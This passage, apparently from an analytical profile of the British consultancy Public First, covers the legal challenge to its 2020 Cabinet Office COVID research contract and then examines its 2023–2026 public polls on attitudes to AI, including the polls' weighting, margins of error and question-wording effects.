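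Officials took much longer over the paperwork. Stratton first proposed a contract worth up to £2.5 million that could run for nine months. A government purchasing official replied that he was uneasy about spending so much without a competition, and that other suppliers should have a chance if the need lasted beyond 12 weeks. They settled on six months and a ceiling of £840,000. The department awarded the contract on 5 June, backdated to 3 March. It paid only for the work it ordered, which came to £564,393.67. The last £98,000 was for focus groups in July about economic recovery and Scotland's place in the United Kingdom.

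The department normally bought research by inviting bids from a list of more than 300 approved suppliers. Public First was on the list, but no other firm had a chance to bid, and its founders, Frayne and Wolf, were friends of Cummings, who had recommended them. Frayne and Cummings had campaigned together against the euro and the north-east assembly, founded a think tank called the New Frontiers Foundation, and served under Gove at the Department for Education. Wolf had worked for Gove and Cummings, and Cummings had worked for NSN in its first years. Cummings told the court that he had not met Frayne since 2016 and would never hire people because they were friends. He said that knowing them was "a bonus, not a problem", since he needed people he could trust in an emergency.

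Some officials saw it less favourably at the time. Catherine Hunt, who ran the research team, complained in an email of 17 March that the agency belonged to Cummings's "mates" and was getting all the work with no contract. In November 2020 the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, found in *Government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* that the Cabinet Office had not documented why it chose Public First, why it used emergency rules, or whether it had considered any conflict of interest.

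### Two courts and an imaginary observer

The Good Law Project, a non-profit group that uses the courts to hold government to account, challenged the award in July 2020. It argued that the department had no right to skip a competition, that six months was too long, and that the choice of Public First gave an appearance of bias.

Public bodies in Britain had to advertise large contracts and let companies compete for them. The 2015 regulations allowed a buyer to skip the competition when events it could not foresee, and had not caused, left no time for one, but only as far as was "strictly necessary". O'Farrell decided that the department met these conditions and rejected the first two arguments. The fastest competition would have taken about two weeks, and Number 10 wanted results overnight. She also accepted the six-month term, because nobody in the spring of 2020 knew how long the emergency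 would last.

The third, apparent bias, did not require proof that anyone had favoured a friend, and the Good Law Project did not allege that anyone had. English judges test for apparent bias by imagining a fair-minded observer who knows all the facts, hears both sides and is not unduly suspicious. If that observer would see a real possibility that the decision-maker was biased, the decision is unlawful.

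O'Farrell did not think friendship alone would worry such a person, because political research is a small industry in which people know one another. She also held that Cummings could judge the firm impartially. But given the friendship and the lack of competition, she thought officials had to be able to show that they had chosen Public First on objective grounds. They had set no criteria, had not searched the list of suppliers and had not contacted another agency. The government argued that there had been no time to brief anyone new. O'Farrell pointed out that Public First had also been new to the subject, and that Stratton had briefed it by telephone. On 9 June 2021 she ruled that the award gave rise to apparent bias and was unlawful.

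The government appealed, and in January 2022 three senior judges unanimously reversed her decision. Burnett, Coulson and Carr (2022), in *Good Law Project v Minister for the Cabinet Office*, found it contradictory. They said that if the emergency allowed the minister to deal with a single company, he had no duty to compare it with others. A fair-minded observer would know this and would not become suspicious just because officials had skipped a step the law did not require. The judges said O'Farrell had in effect invented a lighter set of procurement rules, and that this point was enough to decide the appeal.

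The appeal judges also thought O'Farrell had been wrong to set aside the officials' evidence. Hunt, who had been scathing in her email, told the court that only Public First and Britain Thinks had the scale and experience for the work in March 2020. Aiken said it would have been "utterly impractical" to use someone else. The other side had not challenged either statement, and a court reviewing a government decision normally accepts unchallenged evidence. O'Farrell had objected that these reasons were not part of the decision when officials made it, but the judges answered that people can have reasons without writing them down.

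Burnett and colleagues went further and doubted whether the rule on apparent bias applied at all when a minister simply buys a service, because judges had developed it for people who decide between competing claims. They left that question open because neither side had raised it. They also rejected the Good Law Project's own appeal on the emergency rules and the length of the contract. Markson (2022) reported in *Cabinet Office wins court appeal over contract awarded to Cummings-linked firm* that the group planned to take the case to the Supreme Court.

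Neither court found that Public First had done anything wrong. The Good Law Project had sued the minister, and the firm took part only as an "interested party". Even the 2021 ruling was about how officials had chosen the firm. Nobody in the case criticised the quality of its research, and the appeal judges repeated praise of it as "a brilliant job". But the courts did not rule that the firm was the best choice or that it gave good value. O'Farrell treated the price as irrelevant to bias, and the appeal judges asked only whether the minister had acted lawfully.

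The appeal ruling is the more convincing of the two on the decision of 28 February, when officials had hours to act and a research team already at work. It is a weaker defence of what they did in the following months. On 21 April the purchasing officials asked for a clear justification for choosing Public First over other suppliers. Stratton explained the next day why the department wanted to keep the company, which had by then built up useful knowledge, but did not compare it with another agency. Hunt said that a competition her team ran that July took just over two months. A competition that began in April might have finished before the focus groups on Scotland and the economy, which had little to do with the emergency. Both courts treated those groups as a matter of how the department later used the contract, which a rival company could have challenged separately, though none did.

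### More staff and a new owner

The firm's Conservative connections were at the centre of the case, but its staff came from several parties. An early partner, Natascha Engel, had been a Labour MP and a deputy speaker of the House of Commons. Tom Hamilton, who led the social policy team, had prepared Labour leaders for Prime Minister's Questions, and Yasmeen Sebanna had advised Keir Starmer for five years before she joined to run the public sector team. Denise Baron, a director of opinion research, had worked on campaigns for the Liberal Democrats and for Democrats in the United States. The Conservative recruits included Mike Crowhurst, the former NSN director who had advised Downing Street on education, and Jack Airey, who had advised two prime ministers on housing.

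This mix made commercial sense. A consultancy that depended on one party would have lost much of its value when that party lost power, and clients needed people who understood how a Labour government would think. The mix also means that describing the firm as an arm of the Conservative Party is too simple, though both founders came from Conservative circles.

Public First became more open about its clients as it grew. In July 2019 its website named none of them, according to Powerbase's *Public First*, and mentioned only "some of the world's biggest businesses", government departments, charities and others. Frayne told the Lords in 2024 that anyone could read about the clients on the firm's website and on that of the PRCA, a body that regulates lobbying firms. Public First also belongs to the British Polling Council, which oversees polling standards with the Market Research Society.

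The company had 57 employees and net assets of £6.56 million at the end of 2024, according to Endole's *Public First Limited*, a summary of its filings. It had 40 employees at the end of its previous accounting period. On 24 March 2025 Stonehaven Global Holdings, the parent of another London consultancy, took control. Wolf stayed on as chief executive and joined the parent company's board, while Frayne became an adviser. The enlarged group had about 150 consultants.

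Bater (2025), in *Public First joins Stonehaven Group to bolster international economics and policy expansion*, reported that the sale was meant to help the firm expand abroad, starting with an office in Washington that spring, and add to its expertise in data and policy. Wolf also said that Stonehaven would help clients "campaign to change policy", which they increasingly demanded. Public First has since opened the Washington office and runs regular polls in Britain and the United States with the news organisation POLITICO.

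## How Public First came to work on AI, and what it found

By mid-2019 technology policy took up around 70 per cent of Wolf's time at Public First, she told Dickens, although she was still better known for her work on schools. She had already dealt with technology at Amplify and in Downing Street. During the pandemic she discussed cloud computing with a government minister on a Spectator podcast sponsored by AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

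The firm also built a technology team. Its head, Amy Price, joined Public First in 2022 and had earlier run policy for the Publishers Association, a British trade body. According to Public First, her clients have included Google, Meta, Uber, Sky and Pearson, and she helps them develop "compelling policy positions across international markets". Google and Meta develop AI models, so the firm has worked for companies with a large stake in what voters and ministers think of AI.

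### The polls of March 2023

Public First polled 2,003 British adults from 8 to 14 March 2023, just over three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It ran a parallel poll of 2,053 adults in the United States. Murphy (2023) published the tables for both polls in *New Polling on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Jonathan Dupont, the firm's partner for economics, wrote the British report, *What does the public think about AI?* (2023), with Seb Wride, who ran its polling, and Vinous Ali. The three wrote the American report, which has the same title, with Jude Wilson (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023). Wolf is not an author of either report.

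Despite its American polling, the firm has no connection with Public First Action, an American campaign group that supports candidates who favour regulating AI.

In Britain, 62 per cent supported a new government agency to regulate AI models, similar to the one that regulates medicines. Only 20 per cent thought it a good idea to ban new research into AI, and 42 per cent wanted the government to spend more on it. In the United States, 50 per cent supported an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. Part of the difference may come from people judging the medicines regulator they knew. The American report also finds majority support in every group it tested, which is hard to reconcile with 50 per cent support overall.

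In the British poll, 21 per cent of all respondents put the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction within a hundred years at 10 per cent or more. Among those who expressed an opinion, the share was 27 per cent. Both figures can be right if about a fifth of the sample gave no answer. The American report describes its own figure of 19 per cent as "just over a quarter", probably because of a mix-up between the two ways of counting.

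However, AI was not among people's main fears. When Dupont and colleagues asked British respondents about dangers over the next fifty years, 49 per cent were worried about AI, compared with 83 per cent about a major international war and 77 per cent about climate change. AI also came last when people chose which of these dangers could cause civilisation to break down.

The typical respondent expected an AI "as smart as a human" in the 2030s, and 21 per cent thought one already existed. But 49 per cent said such an AI would have to feel emotions. Researchers usually define artificial general intelligence by the tasks a system can do, so these answers are a poor guide to whether the public agrees with researchers' forecasts.

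The poll also covered the dispute between AI companies and the people whose work trains their models. Thirty-seven per cent said that companies should always need explicit permission, 21 per cent would let them use anything unless its creator had opted out, and 20 per cent would let them use anything publicly available. Far more people, 57 per cent, would let humans learn from any text or image. Asked why they had answered differently, 78 per cent chose the explanation that humans and computers are different, though this does little to explain why the two should be treated differently.

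### The 2024 survey

In 2024 Public First repeated the survey with the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* gives the British sample as "over 2,000". The report, *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Baron and colleagues, 2024), came out in June, and a web version with the same title (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) followed in July. The June version gives the share of regular chatbot users as 13 per cent in its summary and 15 per cent later, while the web version gives 13 per cent in both places.

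Respondents went through a list of policies and could say that each should happen now, might be needed later, or was a bad idea. Most of the proposed rules had majority support:

| Policy | Wanted it now |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated content clearly | 76% |
| Make AI companies legally liable for harm from their technology | 70% |
| Make companies disclose details of their models, such as training data and safety testing | 68% |
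| Create an intergovernmental body to monitor AI safety | 68% |
| Ban exports of advanced AI to hostile governments | 65% |
| Keep track of data centres and advanced chips | 63% |
| Ban AI-generated content in political campaigns | 57% |
| Ban new research into AI | 17% |

The research ban was the only policy that more people called a bad idea (40 per cent) than wanted now (17 per cent), though about half the population were open to it at some point.

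The survey also asked about superintelligence, meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than any human. Trying to create one was a good idea to 21 per cent of respondents and a bad idea to 51 per cent, while 60 per cent called it dangerous. Forty per cent said they had not known that leading AI laboratories were already pursuing this goal. Asked about the next century, 24 per cent saw more than a 10 per cent chance that a superintelligence would cause human extinction. This is not reliable evidence that fear has grown since 2023, because the earlier question was about "advanced AI".

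Finally, respondents had to choose between two priorities for the UK: 39 per cent chose staying at the technological frontier, 43 per cent chose developing AI responsibly even if countries like China took the lead, and 18 per cent did not know.

### How much a four-point gap means

Public First weights such figures before publishing them, because some kinds of people answer surveys more readily than others. Each answer from an under-represented group counts as more than one person's, and each answer from an over-represented group counts as less. The *Polling Methodological Note* (2026) from Verian, another British polling company, shows the effect in a survey of 1,427 adults. Verian interviewed 46 men aged 18 to 24, when a representative sample would have had 77, so each counted as about 1.7 people on average. It interviewed 157 women aged 45 to 54 when it needed 112, so each counted as about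 0.7 on average.

Public First uses raking, which adjusts a sample for several traits in turn. The firm first matches the sample to the population on combinations of age and sex, such as women under 25. It then does the same for region and for social grade, a classification based on occupation. Each step makes the earlier matches slightly less exact, so a computer repeats the cycle until the sample matches the population on all these traits.

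Raking can correct only for the traits on the list. Verian also adjusts for education and past voting, which do not appear in the method notes to Public First's 2023 and 2026 polls. Non-voters in the 2024 election made up 46 per cent of the adult population but only 27 per cent of Verian's respondents. If people who answer surveys are also keener on technology than people who don't, weighting by age and region will not fully remove the difference.

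Even a perfectly random sample leaves some uncertainty, because another 2,000 people would give slightly different answers. Pollsters express this as a margin of error, usually at the 95 per cent level, which means that if they repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 results would fall within that margin of the true figure. If 43 per cent of a sample of 2,000 people give a particular answer, the margin is about 2.2 points.

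The margin on the gap between two answers to the same question is larger, because a person who switches from one to the other lowers one share and raises the other. For two shares p and q in a sample of n people, the margin is:

1.96 × √[(p + q − (p − q)²) ÷ n]

With p = 0.43, q = 0.39 and n = 2,000, the part under the square root is about 0.00041. Its root is 0.0202, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 0.040, or 4.0 points. Responsible development's lead is also four points, so the true lead could be anywhere from zero to about eight points, and ITIF was right to describe the public as divided.

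That calculation makes the poll look more precise than it is, because weighting usually widens the margin and the formula assumes a random sample. Public First describes its polls as online surveys, which firms normally run on panels that people choose to join. Verian instead recruits its panel from addresses drawn at random from the Royal Mail's database, which costs more. Even then, only 24 per cent of the panel members it invited to this survey took part. A margin of error does not account for the people who never joined or never answered.

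### What changes with the question

The choice of question changed the results of the 2024 survey by much more than four points. The survey's list of policies mentioned no drawbacks, so respondents could approve of labels, liability and disclosure without giving anything up. They could therefore support many rules even though 56 per cent also agreed that the country should move cautiously before making new ones.

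The choice between the frontier and responsible development did include a drawback, but only for one option. Choosing responsible development meant accepting a slower pace and a Chinese lead, while the frontier option offered the world's most powerful systems with no mention of risk. But "responsibly" is a flattering word, and few people would want to choose its opposite. These biases push the results in opposite directions, and we can't tell from the poll which was stronger.

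A separate question asked about the pace of advanced AI without mentioning China or responsibility. In Dupont and colleagues' results, 40 per cent wanted to slow development, 35 per cent to keep the current pace and 10 per cent to accelerate. The two questions are not exactly comparable, because this one offered a middle option and followed others about superintelligence. But the results suggest that much of the support for staying at the frontier comes from fear of falling behind other countries rather than enthusiasm for faster AI.

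Support for AI in medicine depended just as much on conditions. When the survey first asked about using AI to diagnose patients, 38 per cent were in favour and 35 per cent against. Support rose to 73 per cent if a doctor double-checked the result, while more than two-thirds were opposed if patients had no choice. These later answers are more useful than the first result to anyone designing a policy, because they show what people would want changed.

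The policy questions are good evidence that few people object to basic rules on AI, but much weaker evidence that the public would keep supporting those rules once opponents began to talk about China. The forced-choice question is a better guide to that.

### The polls of 2026

In 2026 Public First polled on AI for at least two technology companies. One was Tools for Humanity, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded and which develops a system that scans people's eyes to prove they are human. *New polling for Tools for Humanity* (Bezalel, 2026) describes an online survey of 2,004 British adults from 2 to 7 January. The survey covered how AI had changed people's experience of the internet, including scams and fraud, and how they would prefer to verify identity online.

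Google commissioned two larger surveys, published on 30 June in *New Polling for Google UK* (Walkden, 2026). Public First surveyed 5,583 adults between 20 March and 2 April and another 2,019 between 20 and 26 March, asking about AI and Google's services. By the usual formula, the maximum margin of error on a single percentage is about 1.3 points for a sample of 5,583, compared with about 2.2 for a sample of about 2,000. A larger sample does not correct for a panel that attracts the wrong mix of people. For both clients, the firm posted tables with a short note on method instead of a report like those of 2023 and 2024.

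Verian's independent survey of British adults, from December 2025, shortly before these polls, found that 43 per cent used AI tools at least a few times a week and 33 per cent never did. Only 18 per cent were confident that people were using AI responsibly, while 47 per cent were not, and 72 per cent were concerned about AI replacing human judgement in critical decisions. Even allowing for different definitions, regular use had clearly grown since 2024, when Public First put it at 13 per cent, but greater use had not brought much trust.

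Other comparisons between the two firms' results are less reliable. In 2024 Public First found that 53 per cent were not confident they could detect AI-generated content, whereas Verian found only 28 per cent. These figures are not good evidence that people had become better at spotting fakes, or thought they had, because Verian offered a neutral answer, which 21 per cent chose, and counted separately the 10 per cent who had not heard of AI tools.

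American polls in 2026 recorded much more alarm. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In 2023, by comparison, 19 per cent of Americans gave extinction at least a 10 per cent chance. Americans may well have become more worried, but people can also be concerned about an outcome they think very unlikely.

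*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from that year. Each poll used different wording, but in all five a majority of American adults, between 55 and 77 per cent, said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. This agreement makes the general finding solid, though no single poll's percentage is reliable on its own.

### When technology companies pay

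Google and Tools for Humanity both have a commercial interest in what their polls find. A client can benefit without falsifying anything, by choosing the subject, influencing the questions and publicising the answers that suit it. Tools for Humanity, for example, paid for a survey about online fraud and identity checks while it was developing an identity check. Respondents might have been readier to accept such a check if they had just been thinking about scams.

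Public First's main safeguard is disclosure, and it promises to follow the British Polling Council's rules. The pages for both clients name the company that paid, give the dates, sample size and weighting, and provide tables to download. Readers can use the tables to check whether a headline matches the results.

This protects well against misreporting but less well against a slanted choice of questions, because tables don't show which questions the client left out or any polls it kept private.

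The earlier reports count somewhat in the firm's favour. Public First already worked for technology companies, yet it published findings that were awkward for AI developers, with majorities for legal liability and disclosure and little support for training on anything publicly available. However, the method note to the 2023 British report names no client, and ITIF describes the 2024 survey as a partnership with a think tank. The reports therefore show that the firm will publish inconvenient results, but not whether it would do so when a technology company is paying for the research.

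### Wolf's own views on AI

No dated public statement by Wolf about AI has been found. The closest is an article on classroom technology that she wrote for Tes in March 2017. According to its summary, technology evangelists overlooked the quality of the content and the time teachers had to use it. She formed this view of education software after her time at Amplify, and it has little bearing on the AI systems that came later.

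Wolf does not mention AI in her June 2026 Spectator article either, although it is about the economic future of the young. She reported that people turning 30 that year earned 7 per cent less in real terms than 30-year-olds had two decades earlier, while pensioners' incomes were 6 per cent higher. She blamed politicians' reluctance to make hard choices on pensions, health spending, infrastructure and housing. In her firm's 2024 survey, 66 per cent of British adults thought AI was likely to increase unemployment, but Wolf does not say in any of these articles whether she agrees. The 62 per cent support for a regulator in 2023 is also not evidence that she supports one.
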